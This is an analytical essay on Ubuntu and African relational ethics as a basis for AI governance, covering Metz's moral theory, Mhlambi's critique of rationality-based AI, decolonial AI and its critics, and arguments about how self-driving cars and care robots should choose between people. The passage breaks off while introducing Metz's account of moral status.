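# Ubuntu and African relational ethics as a basis for AI governance

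## What Ubuntu is and how Metz made it a moral theory

Ubuntu is a Southern African moral outlook which holds that people become persons through their relations with others. The word comes from the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa, and means roughly "humanness"; Sotho-Tswana speakers say *botho* and Shona speakers say *hunhu*. Ubuntu is a relational ethic, which means it bases right and wrong on relations between people rather than on individual welfare or autonomy. Since about 2020, several writers have proposed it as a basis for judging and governing artificial intelligence, chiefly the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi and the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, an American who has spent most of his career in South Africa. South Africans have disputed the meaning of ubuntu since the end of apartheid.

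### Becoming a person

Most accounts begin with the proverb *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Metz (2011) argues that speakers mean something more demanding than that nobody grows up or gets by alone, which is how the English translation sounds. "Person" here is a term of praise. Someone can be more or less of a person, and the goal of a life is to become a full one by living in community with others. People may say that a cruel or indifferent man is not a person, or call him an animal, without doubting that he is biologically human. Archbishop Desmond Tutu explained that to praise someone highly is to say that he or she *has* ubuntu.

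African philosophers disagree about how much power this gives the community. Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, took the strong communitarian position that people grow into personhood as they take up duties and roles, so a newborn is not yet a person and an adult can fail to become one. He also placed duties before rights, and Oyowe (2013) quotes his view that African societies put the duties individuals owe the collectivity first. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, thought this went too far. His "moderate communitarianism" accepts that the community shapes people and that they owe it heavy duties, but holds that individuals also have dignity and rights that the community does not grant. Metz, in a chapter of Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), quotes Gyekye as saying that communal duties cannot operate "to the detriment of individual rights". Critics,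 including Bernard Matolino, have replied that Gyekye's position reduces to Menkiti's.

The disagreement matters in practice because, if moral standing depends on how well a person behaves, someone who behaves badly has less of it than Nelson Mandela. It is then hard to explain why the two should have the same right to life.

### Ubuntu in South African public life

Ubuntu entered South African law while its meaning was still unsettled. The epilogue of the 1993 interim constitution named it as a value to guide the country after apartheid, but the final 1996 constitution does not mention it (Metz, 2014). Judges have used the idea under both constitutions. In the 1995 case that ended the death penalty, members of the Constitutional Court held that execution was incompatible with ubuntu. In a later eviction case, the court called ubuntu "a unifying motif of the Bill of Rights".

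Outside the courts, people mostly associate Ubuntu with the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Tutu chaired. The commission could grant amnesty for political crimes in return for full disclosure. Metz reports the usual view that Ubuntu was part of the basis for the commission's preference for restoring relations over punishing offenders.

The word's use in law has also drawn complaints of vagueness. Metz cites a commentator who said that its legal meaning "depends on what a judge had for breakfast", and a Constitutional Court justice, friendly to the idea, who wrote that one can only know it on seeing it. In "The End of Ubuntu" (2013), Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi went further, arguing that Ubuntu belonged to small, close-knit societies and that modern life has ended the conditions for it. In their view, it is now a project of the new political elite, who use the word to narrow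 debate about how to live. They concluded that politicians and academics should stop appealing to it.

Metz replied the next year, in "Just the Beginning for Ubuntu", that misuse by elites does not discredit an ethic and that serious work on its place in modern society had barely started. He had already answered the charge of anachronism in 2011, arguing that South African lawyers speak of "Roman-Dutch law" without reproducing everything the Romans or the Dutch did, and that people today may likewise rework Ubuntu in light of their best current moral understanding. This seems a good defence of a moral principle but a weaker defence of a way of life, which was a large part of what Matolino and Kwindingwi thought had disappeared. In *A Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2022) acknowledges that ancestors play no essential role in his version and that he has sometimes given up what some would call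 Africanness to reach philosophers elsewhere. One critic calls this selectivity cultural imperialism.

### From the proverb to a principle

Metz thought the proverb could not decide particular cases. In *The Motivation for "Toward an African Moral Theory"*, a 2007 introduction to his work, he imagines a judge sentencing an offender. Telling the judge that a person is a person through other persons, or that Ubuntu favours compassion, does not help, because the judge must still decide whether to show compassion to the offender or the victim. Metz wanted one principle stating what makes right actions right, comparable to those of utilitarianism (the right act is the one expected to produce the most well-being, counting everyone equally) and Kantianism (wrong acts degrade people's capacity to govern themselves).

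He looked for it by testing candidates against judgments that people already hold. The version in Ukpokolo's volume lists twelve. Six are common in both Africa and the West, namely that it is wrong to rape, deceive, steal, discriminate by race, kill innocent people for money, or break promises for marginal gain. Metz says the other six are more widespread in sub-Saharan Africa. People who hold them favour consensus over majority rule, reconciliation over retribution, cooperation over competition in creating wealth, and need over individual rights in distributing it. They also believe that people have some duty to uphold custom and to marry and have children.

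Most readings of Ubuntu in the literature fail to account for at least one item on this list. Respect for human life does not explain why breaking a promise is wrong, since a broken promise need not endanger anyone's life. A duty to promote well-being does not easily rule out a secret theft that does more good than harm. Gyekye's combination of well-being and rights solves that problem, but it gives no strong reason to seek consensus when majority voting would make people better off. On the most popular reading, people should realise themselves through others. Metz objects that the best explanation of why someone should help a neighbour is that it would be good for the neighbour, not that it would make the helper a better person.

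The reading he kept comes from Tutu, who called social harmony the greatest good. Metz gives harmony a definite content by analysing communal relationship into two parts:

- *Identity* is sharing a way of life. People think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and coordinate their behaviour toward common ends.
- *Solidarity* is caring for one another's quality of life. People help each other, and do so out of sympathy and for the other's sake.

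Identity and solidarity can each exist without the other. Workers and managers in a firm can share an identity without working for each other's good, and an anonymous donor can show solidarity with people without sharing an identity with them. Metz thinks English speakers call the combination friendship, or love in a broad sense.

In 2007 Metz based a moral principle on this: "An action is right just insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord". On this view, an action that fails to build community is wrong to that extent. He conceded the same year that the principle was purely consequentialist, judging acts only by their results, and that it was implausible as it stood. In a 2011 article he explained that if the only task is to maximise friendly relationships, a doctor may kill one healthy person and give the organs to three patients, provided more friendship results in the long run.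 Metz therefore revised the principle to say that people must *honour* communal relationships, which means being friendly themselves and encouraging friendliness in others without using very unfriendly means.

By 2014 Metz had also changed what his theory requires people to respect. He wrote that "an act is wrong insofar as it degrades a person's special ability" to enter relationships of identity and solidarity. The theory now requires respect for the capacity for community, whether or not anyone is exercising it. Metz keeps this version in the 2022 book and restates it in response to new critics in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025). His arguments about programming machines and about which beings have moral status draw on the same relational ethic.

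A broken promise shows how Metz's theory differs from utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Suppose Lindiwe has promised to drive her neighbour to a clinic on Friday, and then someone offers her a well-paid shift that day. A utilitarian weighs the wages against the missed appointment, the neighbour's distress and the damage to trust on the street. If the wages outweigh the rest, Lindiwe should take the shift, and the case for taking it is stronger if she can hide her reason. A Kantian objects that the neighbour arranged her day around the promise, so breaking it for money would disregard her power to plan her own life. On Metz's theory, Lindiwe would be treating someone capable of friendship in an unfriendly way, because she would abandon a joint project without asking (a failure of identity) and put a small gain of her own before her neighbour's health (a failure of solidarity).

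The Kantian and Ubuntu verdicts agree here, as expected, since Metz chose his principle partly because it fits judgments that everyone shares. The theories differ more on what should happen afterwards. In Metz's sentencing case, the Kantian judge considers what the offender deserves and the utilitarian considers deterrence, while the Ubuntu judge seeks the sentence most likely to reconcile offender and victim. Metz's theory is less helpful when relationships compete. If Lindiwe had stayed home because a cousin needed her, she would have been choosing between two people with claims on her friendliness, and in 2007 Metz left how to weigh close ties against distant ones for later work.

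### From dignity to human rights

Metz derives human rights from dignity, the high value a being has for its own sake, so it is wrong to treat that being merely as a means. In his 2011 article, he bases dignity on the capacity for communal relationship. Everyone whose capacity is above a threshold has equal dignity, including people who have misused that capacity. He rejects the view that people earn dignity by living communally, because dignity would then be unequal and a peaceful person in solitary confinement would have none for the jailer to violate.

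A human rights violation is then a serious degradation of this capacity, usually through extreme unfriendliness toward someone who has not been similarly unfriendly. Slavery, torture and apartheid qualify because those responsible set their victims apart as inferior, subordinate them, harm them and bear them ill will. Political rights follow because sharing a way of life includes sharing power. Rights to food, housing and education follow partly from solidarity and partly from the fact that poverty shuts people out of communal life. Metz recalls an elderly woman at a public meeting on ubuntu who said that, for her, the problem with being poor was having nothing to give away.

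Force remains permissible when it is necessary to protect or compensate the victims of someone's comparable unfriendliness. In *S v Walters*, the Constitutional Court allowed police to use deadly force against a fleeing suspect who poses no present threat, if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a past crime of serious violence and no other way to make the arrest. Metz's principle forbids this because the shooting would not avert any comparable harm. One may disagree with that conclusion, but a theory specific enough to conflict with a ruling of the country's highest court is not hopelessly vague.

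### Oyowe's objection

Anthony Oyowe, then at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argued that a theory based on communal harmony cannot secure individual freedom. His example is a gay man in a community that abhors homosexuality and sees it as a threat to its harmony. Oyowe sees a problem with each of Metz's three options. If the man's freedom takes priority, harmony is no longer the fundamental value and the theory has become a liberal one. If harmony takes priority, freedom matters only when it serves the group, as critics of Ubuntu feared. If the two count equally, the theory requires people to do incompatible things, and deciding case by case would need a further value that Metz has not supplied.

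Metz replied in 2014 that there is only one value, the capacity for communal relationship, rather than two to rank. Respecting that capacity includes respecting freedom, because being friendly to people means coordinating with them and not subordinating them. Locking the man up for decades would stunt his capacity for friendship and be grossly unfriendly to someone who had wronged nobody. The community's disgust doesn't change this, because Metz defines friendliness by identity and solidarity, and explicitly not by what a majority wants.

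This answers the three-way dilemma, since Oyowe was largely targeting the 2007 wording, which counted discord against an action whatever its source. His other arguments hold up better. Metz says that part of the value of communal relationships is that people come together "of their own accord", and Oyowe infers that Metz's account of dignity really rests on free choice. In earlier writing that Oyowe quotes, Metz responds that the capacity for free choice differs from the capacity for communal relationships, since people can make choices that have nothing to do with anyone else. That is true, but it means the theory protects those choices only indirectly, on the ground that interfering would be unfriendly. This is a strong enough objection to imprisoning the man, but it is less clear what it offers against milder pressure, such as a family and a church who sincerely want his good and press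 him for years to marry a woman. One of the twelve judgments originally used to support the theory was that people have some moral reason to find a heterosexual spouse and have children. This does not contradict the man's right against the state, because a moral reason does not entitle the law to coerce him, but the judgment still counts against him morally.

Quarantine is also an awkward case for Metz. In his 2011 article, he first suggests that the authorities might justifiably confine an innocent carrier of a deadly disease. But when he later states his principle, which ties harsh treatment to prior unfriendliness, his example is a carrier who refuses to isolate. He no longer addresses the innocent carrier, even though that is the case in which freedom and the good of others really conflict.

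Oyowe also holds that a right is an entitlement its owner may insist on even when doing so makes enemies. On this view, if an employer must stop reading staff e-mail, the reason should be the employees' right to privacy, not that the mood in the office would improve. Metz sets this argument aside in his published reply, noting only that having a right is a matter of someone else having a duty.

Motsamai Molefe objected in *Relational Ethics and Partiality* that a morality founded on relationships fails to value the individual for her own sake. Metz's appeal to a capacity that each individual has, even in an isolation cell, goes a long way toward meeting that objection, but it also makes the theory look less communal. Oyowe was still making this criticism in 2022, in a talk titled "Why Metz's moral theory is not all that relational" at the University of Johannesburg's *A Book Symposium with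 Thad Metz*. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, questions both the sense in which the theory is African and whether its single value can ground human rights.

Metz defends his view by arguing that the capacity essentially involves other people, whereas Kant's capacity for self-government does not. Andanda and Düwell (2024), in *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, doubt that the contrast is so sharp. They argue that Kantian ethics also begins from capacities that human beings share, and that people who recognise one another as holders of rights already form a kind of community. Metz answers that he uses "African" and "Western" to label what is salient in a tradition, which leaves room for overlap. Allowing for that overlap, his disagreement with Kant is mainly over which human capacity gives people their dignity.

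## Mhlambi's argument and its relation to decolonial AI

Metz built his theory from moral judgments that people already hold and applies it to several subjects, including AI, whereas Sabelo Mhlambi started from AI. Mhlambi founded Bhala, a start-up that works on language technology for African languages, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sabelo Mhlambi* profile. His case for Ubuntu begins by criticizing how the builders of AI have understood what a person is.

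### From rationality to relation

In *From Rationality to Relationality*, a 2020 discussion paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, Mhlambi argues that Western thought traditionally made rationality the essence of a person. He says this standard never covered everyone, since Enlightenment thinkers gave reasons for denying women and colonised people full personhood. In his view, those exclusions shaped markets, governments and social hierarchies.

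AI inherits the exclusions because those hierarchies shape the data that engineers use and the systems they build. People think of machines as rational, so when a model copies a discriminatory pattern from its data, users take the output for a reasoned judgment and overlook the inequality behind it.

Mhlambi offers Ubuntu as a different standard. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that rationality is a quality someone has, whereas personhood in Mhlambi's sense is a state that people sustain through service to their community, and can lose and regain. Mhlambi judges conduct by three connected pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. The phrase for someone who harms any of these is *akumu-ntu lowo*, "not a person".

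*From Rationality to Relationality*, the Berkman Klein Center's short notice of the paper, gives its conclusion that the harms of AI are in essence violations of relational personhood. Mhlambi is referring especially to automated decision systems, the software that decides or recommends who gets a loan, a job or bail.

The history does not by itself show that rationality is the wrong standard. A Kantian can reply that women and colonised people were rational all along, so those who excluded them misapplied the standard. Mhlambi made this reply easier in *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He said that colonisation "was never about race or domination per se" but was a financial decision, and that racism arose to justify the greed. He added that religion had served as an excuse before rationality did. If he is right, people who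 stood to profit would have found another excuse if they could not have used rationality, and a relational standard might have served that purpose just as well.

Personhood that people can lose seems, if anything, easier to abuse, because whoever speaks for the community can declare that an offender is no longer a person. Human dignity, one of the three pillars, ought to protect offenders too, but it can do so only if it doesn't depend on good conduct. Metz avoids the problem by basing dignity on a capacity that offenders keep.

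### Predictive policing

Wright reports that Mhlambi makes five critiques of AI, including surveillance capitalism and data coloniality. Surveillance capitalism is the practice of watching as much of people's behaviour as possible to predict and then manipulate it. Data coloniality, which other writers call data colonialism, is the extraction of data from people's lives as a continuation of colonial extraction. Mhlambi compares companies that seek new data for their algorithms to colonisers who created a demand for technology in southern Africa and justified it as progress.

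One of Mhlambi's examples of surveillance is predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Suppose a police force gives a risk score to every young man in a township. Sipho is nineteen and has no criminal record, but he scores high because officers patrol his street heavily and make many arrests there. Mhlambi's objection is that the police have reduced Sipho to data points and treated him as separate from his community, which strips him of dignity. This doesn't depend on the more familiar objection that the data are biased because they record where officers went as well as where crimes happened. Wright adds that cutting an individual off from the whole weakens both.

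The police could also score Sipho by his relations, counting how many of his cousins and friends have been in trouble. That system would not treat him as an isolated individual, and it is arguably worse, so the fault cannot simply be that the software ignores relations. The fault must be closer to the police using his relations as evidence against him and doing nothing to sustain them. Metz's account of identity and solidarity offers a way to explain why that is wrong, which the contrast between individual and community does not.

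Under Mhlambi's framework, regulators would judge a system by what it does to a whole community, including its environment and the people at its margins. They would also have to take their time. Mhlambi told an interviewer for Google's People + AI Research, in remarks reproduced by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that this is fine. In Sipho's township, residents would discuss the software before the police bought it.

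But in setting out the pillars, Wright doesn't explain who speaks for the residents, how much agreement is enough, or which pillar takes priority when they conflict. Many of Sipho's neighbours may want the software because they think it will prevent murders. They would be appealing to social harmony and progress, while Sipho would be appealing to dignity.

The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds this gap in much of the literature. Writers describe AI's harms, introduce Ubuntu as a counterpoint and affirm values such as care and solidarity, without showing how Ubuntu changes anyone's reasoning. The legal scholar Kinfe Yilma also thinks Ubuntu is too vague to guide AI. The policing case is a partial answer, because Mhlambi would object even to an unbiased system, while someone who cared only about bias would not. But a defender of privacy would also object to that system,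 without relying on Ubuntu.

### Decolonial AI

By 2022 Mhlambi was talking more about ownership. In the Stanford interview he compared today's technology companies, whose raw material is data, with the multinationals that dominated African economies after independence by taking out raw materials and selling back finished goods. The leaders of the new states called this neo-colonialism. Wright (2022), in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, describes a talk in which Mhlambi cited Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, on winning political independence without economic independence. Mhlambi wanted the decolonisation of AI to start with economic independence.

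He argues that better datasets don't solve this problem, because even a very precise dataset represents society as it is. Engineers have also chosen which problems AI should address, and investors which systems to fund, usually without considering the aims of people elsewhere who will live with the results.

This is the central idea of decolonial AI, a body of work that attributes AI's harms to colonial patterns of power and seeks to undo those patterns. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac set it out in a 2020 paper. RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021) summarises one of their examples, beta-testing, in which organisations try out unfinished software on real users. Some organisations run these trials in countries with weak data protection, or where the law permits a test that would be illegal at home. Critics call this practice "ethics dumping".

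Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, is closer to Mhlambi. Her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), presents relational ethics partly as a challenge to the primacy of rationality and partly as an independent view, with ubuntu as the example. She wants researchers to ground ideas like bias and fairness in context and history. Mhlambi helped draft the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, which calls for historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures".

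These writings often treat a claim about power and a claim about morality as one. The claim about power is that a few foreign companies extract data and profit from poorer countries in ways that continue colonial rule. The moral claim is that people become persons through relations, so AI wrongs them when it damages those relations. Either claim can be true without the other. A Marxist or a Kantian can accept the claim about power without any interest in Ubuntu, and Metz's moral principle does not depend on any account of colonial history. Investigators can test the claim about power by checking who owns the data and where the profits go, but such evidence cannot settle what makes someone a person.

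They also lead to different remedies. If power is the problem, Africans need their own companies, researchers and funds. Mhlambi praises Masakhane, a group of African researchers who build language technology for African languages. But a Johannesburg company could sell the police the software that scores Sipho, and local ownership would not reduce the harm to him. Segun combines the two arguments in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, arguing that the corporate drive to put AI into every part of life conflicts with the communal relations and dignity that African ethics prizes.

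Decolonial pluralism is also in some tension with a moral standard for everyone's AI. In his 2022 talk, Mhlambi said that the world does not need a universal system and that "my worldview is always incomplete". Yet in his 2020 paper he offers Ubuntu as a human rights framework, and human rights are supposed to bind people who have never heard of the philosophy behind them. Perhaps the two positions are compatible if Ubuntu is one of several philosophies used to settle common rules, with as much authority as its arguments justify, though that is a more modest role than replacing the Western idea of the person.

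### Relational autonomy

AI ethics guidelines commonly include a principle that designers should respect human autonomy. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue that the definition of autonomy in these guidelines, as rational self-determination, is too narrow and so leaves out many of the ways AI can violate autonomy, especially those tied to colonisation. They propose relational autonomy instead, the view that social relations form and sustain a person's capacity to direct their own life.

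Tiribelli expands on the argument in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*, an essay of the same year. The guidelines tend to reduce autonomy to control over AI, privacy and the freedom to withdraw consent. But oppression may already have shaped both people's options and the judgments they use to choose among them. Someone may then reason well and still only be rationalising a bad situation.

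Naledi, a hypothetical market trader, cannot get a bank loan. A phone app offers her one if she lets it read her contacts, and she understands the terms and agrees. Under the narrow definition, the lender has respected her autonomy. Under the relational definition, it also matters that she had nowhere else to borrow and that the company can shame her in front of her friends if she pays late. A rule against contacting a borrower's friends would help her, as would a local savings cooperative, but a clearer consent form wouldn't help much.

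The danger is paternalism, because an official who thinks oppression has distorted Naledi's choices may feel free to overrule them. Tiribelli stresses recognition and solidarity as ways to strengthen people's agency, which suggests that officials should not overrule people's choices. Still, a regulator who bans the app and does nothing else leaves Naledi without a loan.

Tiribelli also opposes correcting bias merely by equalising a system's results across groups. Her example is software that US hospitals used to decide who should get extra care. It used past medical spending to measure need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. She wants designers to use AI's ability to find patterns to investigate why the spending was lower. A better measure of need would surely have removed much of the software's error, so Mhlambi goes too far when he says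 that having more data "doesn't solve anything". But a better measure would not have changed the reasons for the unequal spending.

In a later work, *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, Tiribelli (2026) turns from autonomy to personhood and identity, and examines Ubuntu alongside the ethics of the Mapuche of Chile and Argentina and the Māori of New Zealand. She finds their core values largely missing from mainstream AI ethics and argues that current uses of AI undermine them. To connect these traditions with Western ethics, she proposes "Two-Eyed Seeing", an Indigenous approach that brings both kinds of knowledge to a problem. This is more plausible than asking people to replace rationality with relation, because a capacity for self-direction can depend on other people and still involve reasoning.

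### Objections to relationality

Mimi St Johns, in *Against Relationality*, a reply to a 2021 article by Birhane, accepts that Western rationality and colonialism have a long shared history. But St Johns objects that Birhane's alternative, an AI ethics that attends to the "lived experience" of marginalised people, relies on an idea that is itself Western and goes back to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. The idea also isn't tied to one political position, since Ernst Jünger, a right-wing critic of the Weimar Republic, based a book about the First World War on his inner experience. St Johns adds that African traditions include patriarchy and hierarchy, which Birhane does not address.

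An idea's origin does not determine its merit, so Dilthey is a problem only for someone who says that the West lacks relational thought. Jünger is a better example. Experience can show who is suffering, but deciding how to respond requires a moral standard, which conflicting experiences do not supply. Ubuntu may supply one, although anyone who uses it then has to say which parts of the tradition to keep.

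St Johns also defends statistics. Without them, doctors could not show that Black women in the United States have the highest rate of pregnancy complications, and a refusal to collect data could hide the people Birhane wants to help. This is right, but it is a weaker objection to Birhane than St Johns supposes. In the passage St Johns quotes, Birhane complains that political decisions about what counts as "normal" pass as technical ones. Someone can believe that and still want the hospital figures, as Tiribelli plainly does. According to St Johns, Bayrau and Chinganga, two Stanford authors who defend Birhane, reject the reading that she wants to discard Western ethics altogether. St Johns asks why, in that case, she draws so sharp a contrast between North and South.

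Nhemachena, Hlabangane and Kaundjua (2020), three scholars in Namibia and South Africa, share Mhlambi's anger at data colonialism but argue that talk of relationality helps the companies that extract data. Their article, *Relationality or Hospitality in Twenty-First Century Research?*, in the journal *Modern Africa*, criticises theorists who treat the relations between things as more important than the things themselves and who blur the lines between humans, animals and machines. If a person is only a point in a network, they argue, companies can mine her data like a mineral, without her consent. They add that colonisers also described Africans as indistinct from nature and without boundaries of their own.

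The three defend Ubuntu against this by reading it as an ethic of hospitality, in which hosts can welcome guests only into a home that they control. A person with *hunhu*, or ubuntu, keeps confidences, and proverbs warn against exposing the private affairs of one's family. Much of the article concerns brain implants and "nanobots" with which global elites would control Africans. Its evidence for any such plan is very poor, but its argument about consent doesn't depend on the plan being real.

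This objection has some force against Mhlambi. He condemns surveillance for destroying privacy, which assumes that people have something of their own to withhold. But his theory also includes a "relational model of the universe" and, on Wright's account, he measures both machines and humans by their relations. Nhemachena and colleagues would see this as the blurring they fear. Mhlambi could respond from within Ubuntu by using their proverbs, in which respecting a boundary is part of a good relationship.

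### The charge of cultural imperialism

If AI ethics needs African thought because Western thinkers have dominated the field, then it matters whether the version of Ubuntu it uses is African. Etieyibo (2016) calls Metz's version culturally imperialistic in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, published in the South African journal *Phronimon*. Etieyibo draws on W. E. B. Du Bois, the African American sociologist who described the experience of always seeing oneself through the eyes of others. He argues that Metz makes Ubuntu respectable by fitting it to Western liberalism, though without intending to belittle it.

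Etieyibo would drop the charge if Metz had not added a constraint protecting individual rights, which forbids killing a healthy person for their organs. Etieyibo holds that a properly communitarian theory puts the community's interests first and may permit the killing.

That is a strange position to defend as authentically African. Gyekye would reject it, and Nhemachena and colleagues trace respect for human life and dignity to precolonial Ubuntu. Metz's reply to Oyowe also applies here, because in it he derives rights from community itself.

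Futter raises a separate objection to Metz's method in *Ethical Methodology in Metz’s Theory of Ubuntu* by applying the method to *sophrosyne*, an ancient Greek ideal of character usually translated as temperance or self-control. Searching for one principle of right action misrepresents an ideal of this kind. If ubuntu is also a virtue, the method cannot establish whether it is one virtue among several, the most basic one, or virtue as a whole.

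Felix Mofolo, in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, defends Metz's decision to leave out African metaphysics and religion. Mofolo argues that Metz omitted them so that people both in and outside Africa could accept the theory, not because he thought them irrelevant. This is a reasonable answer to critics who object that the theory leaves out ancestors, but it does not address Etieyibo's complaint, which is about something Metz included. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, questions the omission further. Metz says that moral conclusions cannot follow from metaphysical premises, yet he derives people's moral status from properties that give them value, which is also metaphysics, so Flikschuh asks whether he has rejected only African metaphysics.

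In the University of Pretoria's *Expert lecture*, Metz says that he is not trying to report what Africans have meant by ubuntu, and that he draws "selectively on appealing facets of African thought". A moral theory built this way can be sound, but a technology company would not be listening to Africans just by adopting it, and the exclusion that Mhlambi and Tiribelli object to would remain.

### A rational West and a relational Africa

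Mhlambi and Birhane rely on a contrast that oversimplifies Western thought. Care ethics, which feminist philosophers in the United States developed in the 1980s, starts from people's dependence on one another and the responsibilities that come with it. In 1987 the American philosopher Sandra Harding wrote about "the curious coincidence of feminine and African moralities". Other Western thinkers, including Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, whom St Johns cites, have attacked their own tradition's faith in reason. Dorothea Gädeke observes that if relational thought covers African, feminist, Chinese and possibly Marxist and Christian approaches, it becomes hard to say what these have in common.

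The contrast is too simple on the African side as well. Nhemachena and colleagues cite Shona sayings that praise having ideas of one's own, and another that warns people who refuse advice. They also point out that anthropologists have long described Westerners as self-contained individuals and Africans as porous and relational. A writer who repeats this contrast to praise Africa is still using a description that came from outsiders.

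The narrower claim that survives is that people in the United States and Europe have written most of the guidelines on AI ethics, and have mainly used the strand of their own tradition that ties autonomy to individual rational choice. Feminist philosophers already considered that strand incomplete. A care ethicist would object to Sipho's risk score for much the same reasons as Mhlambi, but might differ from him more over the remedy. The care ethicist would focus on what Sipho and the people around him need. Mhlambi would also have the neighbourhood talk until it reached a consensus, which could take a long time and might be hard on Sipho if most of his neighbours wanted the software.

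## What Ubuntu asks of machines and whether a machine can be a person

Mhlambi judges AI by what it does to a community. Metz asks more narrowly what designers should build a machine to do when it must choose between people. He treats the machine as a tool, so if a self-driving car fails to stop for pedestrians, he blames whoever made it or let it onto the street. He gives his answer in "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021).

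### Four arguments against maximising utility

Metz thinks the dominant answer among writers on the subject has been utilitarian. Utilitarianism is impartial, it resembles people's everyday weighing of costs and benefits, and it seems to give programmers something they can quantify. Metz argues that it conflicts with four beliefs common in African ethics, about dignity, group rights, duties to family and self-sacrifice. His arguments don't rely on his own principle that people must honour communal relationships, so a reader can accept them and still reject his theory.

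Metz argues for dignity using the case of a self-driving car with two critically injured passengers. They will die unless they reach a hospital soon, and the only way to get there in time is to run over a pedestrian. A car built to maximise utility would do it, since two lives outweigh one. Metz holds that respect for the pedestrian forbids it. He grants that the number of lives seems to matter in a different case, where the car must either hit two pedestrians or swerve into one.

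The verdict is surely right, but Metz's account of dignity doesn't quite explain it. He says dignity forbids treating people merely as a means, but the car doesn't use the pedestrian, who is simply in the way. The important difference seems to be that the swerving car was going to hit somebody whatever it did, while the car on its way to hospital endangers someone who was safe.

A utilitarian can also reply that a programmer's decision applies to thousands of cars. If people knew that any of these cars might run them down to save a passenger, they would be afraid to cross the road. Metz discusses another case, in which a sheriff can stop a mob from killing two innocent people by framing and executing one. He answers a similar reply there by stipulating that nobody will ever find out. It is much harder to stipulate this for a product sold to the public.

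Metz criticises only act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own expected results. He sets aside rule-utilitarianism, which asks what general rules would do the most good, because it has had much less influence on writers about AI. Rule-utilitarianism is arguably the more natural version for software, since a program is a set of general rules. But a utilitarian who adopts it to avoid Metz's criticism has accepted his practical conclusion that the car should not maximise utility case by case.

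To illustrate group rights, Metz imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people and making them extract minerals. If enough people abroad benefited, utilitarianism could permit this and forbid the victims to resist, and an automated weapon that followed it would fight for the slavers. Metz thinks automated weapons should help the oppressed no matter how many others benefit. He cites the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which gives peoples a right to resist domination.

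This is a poor test of group rights, because slavery already violates the rights of each enslaved person. A better test would be a harm to a people that wrongs no individual member. If companies build voice assistants only for widely spoken languages, parents may sensibly raise their children speaking those, and a small language may die out without anyone being forced to give it up. Someone who believes in group rights can say that this wrongs a people, but an individualist will find it hard to say who has been wronged.

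Utilitarianism is notorious for demanding self-sacrifice, but Metz objects that it also forbids sacrifices that reduce overall well-being. In his example, a parent sets a care robot to save her sick child before herself in a fire. He thinks she may do so even if putting herself first would leave the world slightly better off. Most people who think that we can give up our own claims will agree, and Metz credits the point to the Anglo-American philosophers Robert Nozick and Michael Slote. A communitarian might be stricter than a liberal about such sacrifices, because if the parent has three other children, their claims on her may mean that she can't decide alone to give up her life.

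### Family first in a public service

The last argument concerns a home robot that can save only one person, its owner's mother or a visitor. A utilitarian robot would work out the expected benefits and might choose the visitor, particularly if the mother is old and sick. Metz says the robot should be hospitable to visitors but save the mother by default, because people owe more to those they have long shared a life with.

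He extends this to a doctor who has programmed a robot to nurse a long-standing patient. The doctor would be wrong to let the robot neglect that patient whenever another doctor's patient had slightly greater needs. This is plausible for one doctor, but if every doctor in a public hospital favoured their own patients in this way, the patients who waited longest would be those with no regular doctor, such as recent migrants.

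The problem is worse in a housing office, where an AI assistant that moved a clerk's cousin up the waiting list would be a tool for corruption. Metz would not defend that. He remarks, while explaining the appeal of utilitarianism, that it would be "patently unjust" for people in power to use public jobs and money to favour their families at the expense of the general welfare. But he doesn't say how designers should tell the two kinds of case apart.

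A machine could take on the duties of the role it serves. A home robot acting for a daughter would owe more to her mother than to a visitor, while housing software acting for an official would owe every applicant the same consideration. This seems right, but it makes putting family first mainly a rule for households, while much of AI governance concerns states and companies.

That affects how distinctive the four arguments are. Metz concedes that Kantians also believe in dignity and let people sacrifice their own happiness for others. He suggests that group rights and putting family first may still count against Kantians, who usually base duties to particular people on promises or on benefits from a cooperative scheme. But his example of group rights works just as well with individual rights. Putting family first is therefore the belief that most clearly separates his African designer from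 a Kantian one, and it is also the hardest to apply outside the home.

The chapter also assumes that someone programs a moral rule into the machine, which developers of current language models mostly don't do. They train a model to predict text, then train it further to give answers that human raters or other models score highly, often using written guidelines. This training does maximise a score, but that score measures how good an answer looks to the rater or model scoring it, not how much well-being it adds.

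Dignity still limits what such models may do. Developers can train for that limit and test it, though they cannot confirm it by reading the code. Putting family first and self-sacrifice become questions about which instructions a model should accept from its user. The argument from group rights applies mainly to the people who decide whom to arm.

### Capacity or conduct

The discussion so far has covered machines only as tools. Philosophers who draw on Ubuntu disagree about whether a machine could have moral status, meaning that people could owe it something for its own sake.

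In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, Metz (2011) bases moral status, like human dignity, on the *capacity* for communal relationship rather than on the ties someone actually has. A being has this capacity as a subject if it can identify with others and show solidarity with them. It has the capacity as an object if typical human beings could include it in a "we", share its goals, sympathise with it, and harm or benefit it.

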